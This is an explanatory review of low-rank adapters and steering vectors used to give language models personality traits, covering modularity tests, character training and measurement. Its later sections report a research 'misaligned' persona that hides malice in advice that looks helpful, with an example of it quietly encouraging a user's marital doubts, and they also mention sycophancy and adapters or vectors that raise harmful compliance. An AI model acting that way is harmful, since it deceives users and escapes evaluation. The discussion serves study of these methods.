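# Low-rank adapters as modules for personality and role behaviour in language models

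## Low-rank adapters and what it takes for a behaviour to be a module

A low-rank adapter is a small trained addition to a language model that changes the model's behaviour without changing its existing weights. The method is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft (*LoRA*, 2021) so that one large model could serve many tasks without a complete retrained copy for each. They tested it on tasks such as summarising conversations and turning plain-language questions into database queries. More recently, researchers have trained adapters for traits closer to character, for example to make a model more agreeable or less neurotic.

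An adapter is a separate file that people can load, swap and delete, so the trait can seem like a part that is added and removed with the file. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) trained ten adapters, one to raise and one to lower each of five personality traits, and report that simple arithmetic on the weights can scale, invert and combine them. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) similarly describes an earlier system, P-Tailor, as trait-specific adapters that allow "modular and controllable personality simulation".

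The adapter file is a module, but the behaviour it produces may not be. To judge whether the behaviour is modular, a reader needs to know what the file contains and needs a stricter definition of "modular" than the usual one.

### Weights, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers, and much of its work consists of multiplying such vectors by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a grid of numbers with d rows and k columns. It turns an input vector x with k entries into an output vector h with d entries:

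h = Wx

Training sets the numbers in these grids. The numbers then stay fixed and determine how likely the model is to produce any given continuation of a text.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers work on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding, its initial vector, and each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them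 cancels it, so a small change to one matrix in an early layer can affect the computation in all of them.

Researchers can also change the stream directly by adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to the model's activations (the numbers passing through it as it runs) to shift its behaviour. To get one for a trait, they run the model on text that shows the trait and on text that does not, average the activations in each group, and subtract one average from the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers these "persona vectors" and notes that adding one with a negative coefficient suppresses the trait. Steering can produce a trait about as well as fine-tuning. In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors for the two ends of each of five traits average 9.60 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of how well each method produces the trait, against 9.61 for a fine-tuned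 version. The benchmark does not measure side effects, but the result shows that adapters are not the only way to adjust personality.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by continuing to train it on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. If fine-tuning turns a weight matrix W₀ into W, the difference ΔW = W − W₀ has as many entries as W₀, so each fully fine-tuned version has to be stored as a whole new model. Hu and colleagues estimated that a hundred fully fine-tuned versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, would take up about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy of the model plus a hundred adapters would take up about 354 gigabytes.

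### The low-rank update

LoRA gets this saving by restricting ΔW to the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, the number of independent directions that the update can use. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs in order to adapt to a task has a low rank even though the weight matrices do not, and in GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices 12,288 entries wide. (How an adapter compares with full fine-tuning in general depends on the task and the training data.)

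For an input vector x, the frozen matrix produces W₀x as before. A reduces x to r numbers, B expands those into a vector of d entries, and the layer adds that vector, multiplied by α/r, to W₀x. At rank one, A is a single row and B a single column, so the adapter computes how far the input points along one direction and adds a proportional amount of one output direction. A steering vector adds the same vector whatever the input is.

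Training adjusts A and B and leaves W₀ unchanged. At the start, A holds random numbers and B holds only zeros, so BA is zero and the adapted model is identical to the original. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradients, which determine which way training moves each number, though it swaps the letters A and B. Each matrix's gradient contains the other matrix as a factor, so if both started at zero, neither could ever change. With only B at zero, B changes at the first step and A can change from the second.

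The trainer chooses the constant α. Dividing it by r keeps the size of the update from depending much on the rank, so changing the rank does not require a new search for good training settings. Hu and colleagues set α to the first rank they tried, while He and colleagues cite later studies that recommend twice the rank. The factor α/r is useful for modularity because it sits outside A and B, so anyone can rescale the update after training.

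A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a typical size, has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-r adapter for it needs r × (4,096 + 4,096) numbers, by the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023).

| Update to one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Trained numbers | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Rank 64 | 524,288 | 3.1% |
| Rank 8 | 65,536 | 0.4% |
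| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |

These figures are for a single matrix, and a model has many. Baines and colleagues trained their personality adapters at rank 64, then found that the trait shift stayed strong even when they reduced the trained adapters to rank one. They leave open whether training at rank one from the start would work as well.

The rank limits how many directions an update can use in each matrix, but not how much of the model's behaviour depends on those directions. The last column of the table therefore does not measure how much the adapter changes.

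### Attached and merged adapters

A trained adapter can run either attached or merged. An attached adapter stays separate and does its small computation beside the frozen matrix, and the layer adds the two results. This requires some extra arithmetic every time the model runs, as He and colleagues point out, contrary to a common belief that LoRA adds no computation. To merge an adapter, someone computes W₀ + (α/r)BA once and stores the result as an ordinary matrix, so the model runs at its original speed.

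Hu and colleagues observe that merging is reversible, since subtracting the update recovers W₀ and a different adapter can then be added. The subtraction requires A and B, and someone who has only the merged model cannot tell from its weights what the adapter contributed. Even with A and B, adding and then subtracting the update can leave small rounding differences because computers store weights at limited precision, so keeping a copy of W₀ is safer.

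Attachable parts for language models are older than LoRA. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) inserted small new layers, now known as bottleneck adapters, into a frozen network. Each adapter reduces a vector to fewer dimensions, applies a nonlinear function and expands the result again. Before training, it barely changes the vector. Adapters slow the model down because they run in sequence with the other layers, by up to 30% when Hu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on short single inputs.

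Much of the talk of modules comes from this line of engineering. *Adapters* (2023), which presents a software library, defines adapters by their parameter efficiency and modularity. *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models*, a survey by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), lists "flexible modular adaptation" among LoRA's advantages, meaning that people can interchange adapters without modifying the base model. The tasks in Houlsby and colleagues' work also do not interact, because a user who wants to sort customer complaints loads only the adapter for complaints. These claims about files and tasks are correct, but personality is a harder case because any one reply shows several traits. The reply that shows a model's warmth also shows whether it got the facts right.

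### Which behaviours are in question

A trait is a tendency that appears across many situations and comes in degrees. The standard set in personality psychology is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists measure these with questionnaires such as the Big Five Inventory, and researchers have applied both the traits and the questionnaires to language models. A trait adapter is a low-rank adapter trained to raise or lower one trait.

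An audit can cover more than five traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) covers 53: 17 for clinical work, 8 for primary-school teaching, 9 for software agents, and a general group of 19 that includes the Big Five. Its inventory describes both the low and high ends of each trait, which is sensible because a model that scores as "less extraverted" might be reserved or might just be writing shorter answers.

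Other behaviours in this literature are less like standing traits. Some are emotion-like reactions to a situation. For example, Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, writes in an increasingly frustrated and desperate way when given puzzles that have no solution. Sycophancy is a social habit of flattering or agreeing with the user regardless of the merits. The best-known case followed an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* recounts that the updated model praised bad ideas and that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Other behaviours belong to assigned characters, such as a clinician or a teacher, where the model has to keep up a role and carry out its duties.

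A persona is the recurring pattern of manner, stated values and choices that a model shows in conversation. The abstract of *Persona Cartography* treats a persona as a position in a space of traits, with the Big Five as the axes. This is convenient, but the Big Five were developed to describe people. Baines and colleagues applied a 72-item questionnaire to 2,500 simulated conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found four factors that best explained the answers. They named these tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. The four factors partly reappeared with other models.

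Psychological terms here refer to measured behaviour, not inner experience. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) argues that a model's questionnaire answers cannot settle how it represents personality internally, because outputs do not always reflect the mechanism behind them. The answers also may not match how the model behaves elsewhere. Baines and colleagues suggest that a model trained to be neurotic might deny it on a questionnaire because neuroticism looks bad. They use a multiple-choice test to measure what a model reports about itself, and a second language model to judge the traits that appear in its free text.

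### Five tests of modularity

People who call a personality adapter modular usually mean that it has several properties, each of which needs its own experiment.

- **Installation:** attaching the adapter produces the behaviour, by comparison with the original model and with a control adapter, which is an adapter trained by the same procedure with no trait to instil.
- **Adjustment:** multiplying the update by a number s, so that the layer uses W₀ + s(α/r)BA, moves the behaviour up or down with s over some useful range.
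- **Removal:** someone can take the behaviour away again and keep the rest of the model as it was.
- **Combination:** two or more adapters, running together, each have roughly the effect that they have alone.
- **Containment:** the adapter changes the intended behaviour and leaves other behaviour alone.

Adjustment depends on the measuring scale as well as on the adapter. Baines and colleagues use a judge's scale from −4 to 4, on which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts with an openness score of 2. The score can fall by 6 points but rise by only 2, so an adapter that raises openness may look weak only because the score cannot go above 4.

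Weight updates from different adapters add exactly, but their effects on behaviour may not, because the model's later computation is not linear in the updates.

Containment is the most demanding test, and the only one that can't be completed, because there is no limit to the other behaviours an adapter might change. A researcher can check the remaining four traits and a mathematics benchmark and find no leak, but the adapter may still have changed something that no one checked. What counts as a leak also depends on what the trainer intended to change. Baines and colleagues found that lowering agreeableness made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests more often. Although their definition of agreeableness includes compliance, it also includes trust, altruism and concern for others, so some of the increase may come from the intended drop in the trait rather than from leakage.

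### Three meanings of removal

Removal needs a section of its own because the word covers three operations that differ a great deal in difficulty.

Detaching an adapter that has not been merged restores the original model exactly, because the frozen weights never changed. No experiment is needed to establish this. It is equally true of a well-behaved adapter and of one that severely damaged the model while attached, so exact restoration is not evidence of how the behaviour was organised.

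Suppression acts on a behaviour that the original model already had. Gemma, for example, shows frustration with no adapter attached, so detaching an adapter cannot remove it. Baines and colleagues reduced the frustration with an adapter trained to lower neuroticism, and also with the opposite adapter multiplied by −1. Both methods leave the weights that produce the frustration in place, so it returns when the adapter is detached. Gemma's frustration therefore passes the test of adjustment, but it has not been permanently removed. The same is true of a trait suppressed with a negative steering vector.

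Extraction is the hard operation. Suppose a company obtains a model that somebody else has fine-tuned and finds that it flatters its users. If the original weights, W₀, are public, the company can subtract them to get ΔW. But ΔW contains all the changes made by the fine-tuning, including the useful ones, and nothing marks which of them cause the flattery. Going back to W₀ discards them all. OpenAI went back to an earlier version in this way when it withdrew the GPT-4o update, but a company without the original weights cannot.

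Such a company is left with suppression, using an adapter or a steering vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* raises the possibility that persona steering could correct unwanted shifts after fine-tuning. Baines and colleagues list it as an open question whether their adapters would still apply cleanly to a model that another fine-tune had given a very different persona. In their closest test, they averaged the weights of Llama's base version with those of its instruction-tuned version. Their adapters kept working on a mixture only a quarter of the way from base to instruction-tuned. Closer to the base version the results got worse, perhaps only because such models are bad at answering multiple-choice questions. These results are encouraging about how well adapters transfer between models, but they don't test extraction.

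### Passing one test and failing another

The five tests would be a needless refinement if adapters tended to pass or fail them together. They do not.

Containment is easy to achieve without installation. At the start of training, when B is zero, an adapter leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so it has no side effects but also doesn't install the intended behaviour. This example is artificial, but it gives a reason to distrust any report of low side effects that doesn't also give the size of the intended effect.

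In *Controllable and Explainable Personality Sliders for LLMs at Inference Time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues grant that ordinary fine-tuning is effective at giving a model a personality, but complain that traits installed this way can't be combined. They call fine-tuning "monolithic" because each mixture of traits requires a separately trained model, and five traits set either high or low already make 32 mixtures.

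Fine-tuning can also achieve its purpose while damaging other abilities. Mai (2025), in *Slimming Down LLMs Without Losing Their Minds*, trained an adapter for Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion weights, on 2,000 examples of instruction-following. Accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning barely changed, going from 60.77% to 61.20%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 33.51% to 3.71%. This is weak evidence for any general claim, because Mai compared only one very small model before and after training, trained no control adapter, and did not directly measure how well the model had learned to follow instructions. It does show that freezing the original weights does not protect the abilities that depend on them.

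Two adapters used together can keep their intended effects but also change other traits in unexpected ways. Baines and colleagues attached an adapter that lowers conscientiousness together with one that raises extraversion. The score for each of these traits was close to its value when only the adapter for that trait was attached, but the effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

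The control adapter trained by Baines and colleagues shows that an adapter can be removed cleanly and still affect behaviour it was not meant to change. They measured how often the model apologises when a user wrongly tells it that it has made a mistake. The control changed that rate almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did, even though the control's training text told the model not to vary on any of the five traits. They suggest that the instruction not to vary may itself push the model towards a particular manner, or that some other part of the training procedure may be responsible. Either way, a comparison with the untouched model would have attributed to agreeableness an effect that training with no target trait nearly produces by itself.

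## Training a trait or a role into an adapter

What an adapter adds to a model comes from the training examples and the objective that scores the model on them, so anyone who claims to have trained a trait into an adapter has to account for both. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) describes both in unusual detail. The researchers tried to reproduce what AI companies call character training, which shapes an assistant's manner and apparent values rather than its knowledge or skill. Anthropic introduced character training with its Claude 3 models in 2024 and has described it only in outline. In his RLHF Book lecture, Nathan Lambert, one of Maiya's co-authors, still calls the practice largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

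### The constitution and the preference pairs

The procedure starts from a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. One line for the humorous persona reads "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The constitution Anthropic published in 2023 instead consisted of instructions for choosing the better of two answers.

Maiya and colleagues wrote eleven constitutions. Eight mostly describe a manner: sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical or poetic. The other three concern values. The flourishing persona puts the good of humanity first and tells hard truths, the loving persona is gentle and validates feelings, and the misaligned persona hides malice in advice that looks helpful. The team tuned the wording of the constitutions based on tests of early models.

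Next, Maiya and colleagues make pairs of answers to the same prompt, one in character and one not. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acts as the teacher. It receives the constitution in a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation), along with an instruction not to mention its traits openly. They also write the first words of its private reasoning, so that this reasoning covers the traits before it answers. The student, the model they want to change, answers the same prompts without these instructions. The teacher's answer is labelled "chosen" and the student's "rejected". Some prompts come from LIMA, a public collection of instruction examples. Others address particular statements in the constitution, and a third model expanded these from a handwritten starting set.

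The training data contain only the prompt and the two answers, not the constitution or the teacher's reasoning. The student therefore has to learn to act as if it had been given the constitution.

The two answers in each pair differ in character, but they also come from different models, and nothing in the training separates the two differences. An adapter could pick up GLM 4.5 Air's usual length and phrasing along with the sarcasm. A control adapter trained on pairs in which the teacher had no constitution would measure this, but Maiya and colleagues don't report one.

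### Direct preference optimisation

The pairs go into direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Older methods of learning from preferences first train a separate reward model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. DPO leaves out the reward model. For a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)) ] )

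Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole answer y, π₀(y) is the probability under the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the chosen answer has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first minus the second increases.

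At the start of training the adapter adds nothing, so π equals π₀, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log(0.5), about 0.69. If training raises the first logarithm to 5 and lowers the second to −5, the gap between them is 10. Maiya and colleagues set β to 0.1, which scales this gap to 1. σ(1) is about 0.73, so the loss falls to about 0.31. Widening the gap further reduces the loss by less and less. With a low β, the gap has to grow wider before these reductions become small, so the model can move further from the original.

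Since only the gap matters, the loss can fall even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided the rejected answer loses probability faster. Maiya and colleagues therefore add a second term that rewards making the chosen answer likely, and a third that penalises the model at each token for departing from the original. They use this combined loss to train a rank-64 adapter with α set to 128, so the scaling factor α/r is 2. Each run uses about 6 million tokens. They repeat this for three student models already tuned to follow instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, where the number before "B" is the size in billions of weights.

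### Training the model on its own self-descriptions

After DPO, the model is already in character most of the time. In the second stage, it writes about itself and is then trained on that text.

Most of the material is self-reflection. The model receives its constitution again in a system prompt and responds to ten requests, such as writing a long Wikipedia-style biography of itself or a letter to an earlier version of itself. Sampling 1,000 responses to each request produces 10,000 texts. One text from the nonchalant Llama model gives "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" as the meaning of its name.

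The other 2,000 texts are self-interactions, in which the model plays both sides of a ten-turn conversation. Half of the conversations start from an instruction that gives the two copies complete freedom, and half from an invitation to reflect. Shorter conversations lacked invention and longer ones tended to become too esoteric to follow. Maiya and colleagues found the self-interactions much more varied in their prose than the self-reflections, and report that including them improved the final model's writing. (Two sarcastic copies discussed in great detail what happens when one watches paint dry.)

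Supervised fine-tuning then uses the 12,000 transcripts, about 8 million tokens. The model learns to predict each next token of the transcripts, and this stage uses no rejected answers. One pass through the transcripts trains a second adapter, again of rank 64.

Finally, Maiya and colleagues merge the two adapters linearly and publish the result as one file for each of the 33 pairings of model and persona. Each adapter has rank 64, so the merged one can have a rank of up to 128. This merge is a much easier case than the combination test in the previous section, because they trained the second adapter on a model that already contained the first. It therefore doesn't show that separately trained adapters would combine.

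### What the trained models prefer

Maiya and colleagues measured what had changed through the models' revealed preferences, which are preferences inferred from choices, rather than by asking the models to describe themselves. A system prompt names two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user request, and a judge model decides which trait the answer shows. The 25,000 judged responses give each trait around 330 comparisons. Maiya and colleagues use the wins and losses to calculate an Elo score, the rating used in chess, for every trait before and after training.

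The adapters shift the models' traits in easily recognisable ways. The flourishing and loving adapters both lower traits such as arrogance, but the flourishing model becomes more ethical and less sycophantic, while the loving model becomes more contemplative and gentle. The misaligned adapter makes the model choose to be argumentative more often and remorseful less often. The scores also spread out, which means the models choose more consistently.

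Training with the loving constitution also makes different models' preferences more similar. Before training, Qwen favours methodical and formal styles, Llama favours a colloquial one, and Gemma's highest-rated trait is "anxious". After training, the average rank correlation between the three models' trait lists rises from 0.44 to 0.87, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The trait lists became more alike, which Maiya and colleagues interpret as convergence on one character. But GLM 4.5 Air was the teacher for all three students and is also the judge in this test, so part of the agreement could come from the students having picked up cues that GLM 4.5 Air associates with a loving manner. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their model-based measurements may be circular and recommend human raters and other judges.

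Maiya and colleagues point out that the constitutions mention only desired traits, and they take the fall in opposing traits as a sign that the model learned the spirit of the text. But Elo scores are relative, so if some traits rise, others must fall, whatever the training did. Which traits fell is still informative, and they were mostly the ones a person would have guessed.

### Whether the character holds under pressure

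A model that is only role-playing a persona should drop it when told to. Maiya and colleagues tested this by appending one of eight instructions, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only.", to each of 500 new prompts. They then identified the persona in each answer with a classifier trained on normal answers from all eleven personas. Models given a persona by a system prompt mostly reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Personas set by steering vectors persisted much better on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. Trained adapters kept their personas best on average, and the two-stage version kept them better than DPO alone.

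In another test, the original model gave the first answer, out of character, and the trained model then responded to "Tell me more". The measure is F1, which is 1 when the classifier identifies every persona correctly. The second training stage raised F1 from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma.

These gains are large, but it is unclear whether introspection itself produced them, because the two-stage models also trained on 8 million more tokens. A fairer comparison would also train the DPO-only model on an equal amount of ordinary in-character conversation. Maiya and colleagues say the mechanism needs further study, for instance by varying the amount and source of the introspective data.

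This kind of robustness also removes one way for users to adjust the model. One of the eight instructions is a plain request to respond in a neutral tone, which a user might make for good reasons, and an adapter that passes the test makes the model ignore it. The operator can still detach the adapter or scale it down.

### What happens to other abilities

Maiya and colleagues ran five standard benchmarks on three of the eleven personas. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, WinoGrande tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick a sensible continuation. ARC Challenge has school science questions, and MMLU has exam questions in many subjects. The percentage scores for Llama and Qwen are as follows.

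| Model and persona | TruthfulQA | WinoGrande | HellaSwag | ARC Challenge | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 45.9 | 72.6 | 60.8 | 59.2 | 67.4 |
| Llama, flourishing | 42.9 | 71.5 | 59.2 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, loving | 45.4 | 71.6 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 65.3 |
| Llama, misaligned | 34.1 | 68.8 | 56.7 | 41.9 | 53.9 |
| Qwen, original | 54.7 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 59.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen, flourishing | 47.9 | 70.2 | 60.4 | 61.3 | 74.2 |
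| Qwen, loving | 47.4 | 70.0 | 59.3 | 60.5 | 74.4 |
| Qwen, misaligned | 35.6 | 67.2 | 58.2 | 52.7 | 73.5 |

Maiya and colleagues conclude that only the misaligned persona lost notable capability, and that this may be by design, since its constitution calls for plausible but misleading answers. A multiple-choice benchmark cannot show whether a model has forgotten the right answer or learned to give a wrong one.

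The conclusion is a little too generous. Qwen lost about seven points on TruthfulQA under both benign personas, with a standard error of 1.2. Llama's scores under those personas fell on all five tests, mostly by small amounts. All three Qwen adapters, including the misaligned one, gained between 7 and 11 points on WinoGrande, which tests pronoun resolution. Benign and misaligned personas are unlikely to improve this skill equally, so the gains probably come from the training procedure. Without a control adapter, we can't separate that effect from the effects of the personas. The losses are still far smaller than the collapse in mathematics that Mai found after ordinary instruction tuning of a much smaller model, but the comparison is loose because Maiya and colleagues didn't test mathematics or programming.

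### Adapters driven by scores, tasks or characters

Open Character Training produces one adapter per persona, and the persona is whatever the constitution describes. Other researchers have divided the work differently.

In *PsychAdapter*, Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built one small module that covers all five traits. Its input is a list of five scores, where 0 is average and +3 or −3 is extreme, and a learned expansion feeds those scores into every layer of the model. On Gemma 2B, the module adds 55,296 parameters, about 0.003% of the model's size. The team trained it on social-media and blog posts, with trait scores that another model had estimated from the language of each post. PsychAdapter is not a LoRA trait adapter in the sense used so far, because a user combines high openness with low extraversion by setting two inputs of one module rather than adding two modules together.

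Vu and colleagues tested this by asking two psychologists with doctorates whether sets of five generated texts came from a low, neutral or high setting of a trait. The psychologists were right 87.3% of the time, against 33.3% for guessing. This is better evidence than most of the field has, because the judges were human experts who did not know the settings. However, the test covered only the two extremes and the middle, and the texts imitate posts by people with a given trait. Highly extraverted output is about parties and friends, for example, while introverted output is about repairing the computer. An assistant made more extraverted in this way would change its topics as well as its manner.

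*Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models* (2024) uses a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate LoRA's A and B matrices from the model's input, which includes the requested Big Five scores. Training adjusts the hypernetwork and leaves the language model frozen. The aim is to produce new mixtures of traits without training an adapter for each. In the paper's experiments, this method did better than a single ordinary adapter trained on the same dialogues. However, GPT-4 scored the personalities in the training dialogues, and the measure of success is also based on GPT-4's scoring.

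For an individual writer, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Profile*, designed CharLoRA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 638 essays by the Chinese author Lu Xun, first to predict the text and then on three tasks: multiple-choice questions about his views, open questions, and rewriting plain sentences in his style. Each task i has its own matrix Bᵢ, and all of them share one matrix A:

h = W₀x + BᵢAx

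In the terms of the previous section, A determines what the adapter reads and Bᵢ determines what it writes. A is meant to hold what is common to the author across tasks, and each Bᵢ is meant to hold the demands of one task. In the style task, 94% of the results matched Lu Xun's style, compared with 53% for the best of the role-play and general models that Wang and colleagues tested.

CharLoRA divides its modules by task, so it offers no way to turn one of Lu Xun's traits up or down. The tasks are also not fully separated. While one task trains, the B matrices of the others stay frozen "to prevent interference", but the shared A keeps changing, which changes every other task's update, BⱼA. Role-play systems such as Neeko avoid this problem by keeping one adapter per character, but they need a new adapter for each new character.

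### Whether full fine-tuning is needed

Full fine-tuning is evidently not needed to install a recognisable persona in a model of up to 8 billion weights, since Maiya and colleagues did it eleven times with adapters. The personality experiments offer little evidence on whether full fine-tuning would work better. Maiya and colleagues trained only adapters, and the fine-tuned model that *PERSONA* uses as its "upper bound" is itself a LoRA adapter of rank 8. *Dynamic Generation of Personalities with Large Language Models* includes a baseline that trains some of the model's own weights but freezes the rest.

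Hu and colleagues found that LoRA performed about as well as full fine-tuning, but none of their tasks measured personality. Their results make it plausible that a low-rank update can encode a trait, which is less demanding than much of what people train adapters to do. The results don't show whether a fully fine-tuned persona would be harder to break or would disturb more of the model's other behaviour.

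Maiya and colleagues suggest that their benchmark scores may have moved so little partly because LoRA limits how far the weights can depart from the original. This explanation matters most for containment, but it is only a guess so far. They also allow that character training may be gentle by nature, or that something else accounts for the result. Training the same personas on the same data while updating all the weights would help test the LoRA explanation.

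### The case for steering instead

A stronger challenge to trait adapters is that they may be unnecessary. In *PERSONA*, steering at a single layer scored 9.60, almost the same as fine-tuning at 9.61.

The tie is less impressive because nearly all the scores are close to the maximum. A judge model rates each end of a trait from 1 to 5, and the benchmark adds the two ratings, so the highest possible score is 10. A prompt containing a model-written description of the trait scores 9.43 without training or steering. Steering also exceeds the "upper bound" set by the adapter on neuroticism (9.79 to 9.42) and openness (9.81 to 9.66). The adapter leads on extraversion (9.86 to 9.45), and its ratings vary less overall. The benchmark supports the claim that several methods can produce a pronounced trait when the questions invite it.

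The vectors do have advantages, including that they combine well. Steering Qwen with "inventive" and "nervous" together gave scores of 87.9 and 44.8 out of 100, almost the same as the 88.4 and 45.6 each gave alone. The two vectors also raised carelessness, which neither targets, from 2.8 to 11.2, exactly the sum of their separate effects. Predictable side effects are easier to plan for, but these results come from a single pair of vectors.

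Maiya and colleagues' results point the other way. Steering lost the persona under pressure on Qwen, and a judge preferred the trained models' coherence in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. One steered answer about vaccines contained long strings of hyphenated words in capitals. But their steering method differed from the one in *PERSONA*. They built each vector from a whole constitution and added it at most of the network's middle layers, with strengths set by hand at 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma. Steering is sensitive to such choices. In *PERSONA*, the "careless" vector raises Qwen's carelessness score to 84.4 when added at layer 20, but only to 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. A poor result from steering can therefore be due to poor tuning. Maiya and colleagues fairly count the need for tuning as a drawback in itself, but that need doesn't show that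 steering can't work.

The two sets of experiments are compatible because they measure different things. *PERSONA* measures how strongly a trait appears in answers to cooperative questions, and on that test steering matches a small adapter. Maiya and colleagues test whether a model told to drop a whole persona keeps it and still writes well, and adapters did better than steering. Nobody has yet run the best steering method and the best adapter on both tests.

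### Whether fine-tuning damages reasoning

Some advocates of steering also claim that changing a model's weights to give it a personality harms its intelligence. *The Geometry of Persona* (Wang, 2025) calls fine-tuning for style "fundamentally destructive" and argues that personality and reasoning occupy separate directions inside the model, so a vector can change one without affecting the other.

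Wang's experiments do not test whether the traits are independent of reasoning. They used one model with half a billion weights, did not include a fine-tuned persona for comparison, and did not report a score on a reasoning benchmark. Wang measured whether the steered text remained coherent, but coherent text can contain bad reasoning. The traits are also independent of one another partly because the training objective penalises trait directions that overlap. Even if they were perfectly independent of one another, they could still affect reasoning.

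*PERSONA* has better, though limited, evidence that steering preserves ability. Its system for adjusting traits during a conversation changed Qwen's MMLU accuracy only from 0.71 to 0.70 and left Llama's at 0.64. Accuracy held steady because the system sets the steering strength automatically, and on MMLU questions it set strengths close to zero. Maiya and colleagues cite earlier work by two other groups in which general capability fell as steering grew stronger.

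Steering also has side effects on safety. Adding the "inventive" vector at ordinary strength raised the success rate of harmful prompts against Qwen from 25.3% to 29.8%. The "nervous" vector lowered it to 21.1%.

Fine-tuning a model for personality may damage it, but this has not been proven. Mai's mathematics scores show that some fine-tuning clearly does damage, and the Qwen personas' lower TruthfulQA scores suggest a milder effect. But most of the benign personas' scores changed only slightly, and no test has shown the alternative succeeding where fine-tuning failed.

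### Why the measures disagree

Much of the argument so far depends on what a researcher counts as having a trait. A questionnaire, a judge reading the model's text, and a test of revealed preferences each involve a different task for the model, so they can produce different results for the same adapter.

A questionnaire measures how an assistant describes itself, which training may have shaped separately from how it behaves. Maiya and colleagues cite a study by Han and colleagues which found that persona prompts mostly shifted models' self-reports and had much less effect on their behaviour. The same gap could arise with the remorseful persona, whose constitution specifies an assistant that talks down its own skills. Such a model might well deny on a questionnaire that it is thorough, but still work as thoroughly as before.

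Scoring a model's text with a judge avoids relying on the model's description of itself, but the score depends on the questions, the judge and the rubric. In *PERSONA*'s own test, the vector for self-interest only raised Qwen's score from 7.7 to 12.6 out of 100, and the paper concludes that safety training blocks the trait. On the external benchmark, steering Llama towards the same end of agreeableness gave a score of 4.75 out of 5, and the paper concludes that steering overcomes safety training. The models, questions and rubrics all differed, so either conclusion could be a result of the particular set-up.

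A poor judge is not the most likely explanation. In *PERSONA*, three human experts also rated 200 responses, and their average ratings correlated with the judge model's at about 0.91. The judge therefore scores a given answer much as people do, but the questions may still have been poorly suited to bring out the trait.

*PERSONA* also includes a compromise between the two methods, which turns each item of a standard 44-item Big Five questionnaire into a scene, has the model respond, and has a judge rate the response. This test covers the same content as the questionnaire without relying on what the model says about itself.

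Revealed preferences measure which of two traits a model adopts when told to adopt one. They rank the traits but don't measure how strongly the model expresses them. A model could choose "gentle" over "arrogant" every time and still write neutrally when it isn't given the choice. The result also depends on how well the model expresses the trait it picks. If it picks "poetic" but writes bad poetry, the judge may record a win for the other trait.

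The misaligned persona is hard to measure with any of these methods, because concealment is part of its character. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, the misaligned Llama answered like a sympathetic counsellor while encouraging doubts about the marriage. A judge scoring that reply for warmth could easily rate it highly. A model that stayed in character would also answer no to a questionnaire item about whether it misleads people.

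## Scaling, reversing and summing personality adapters

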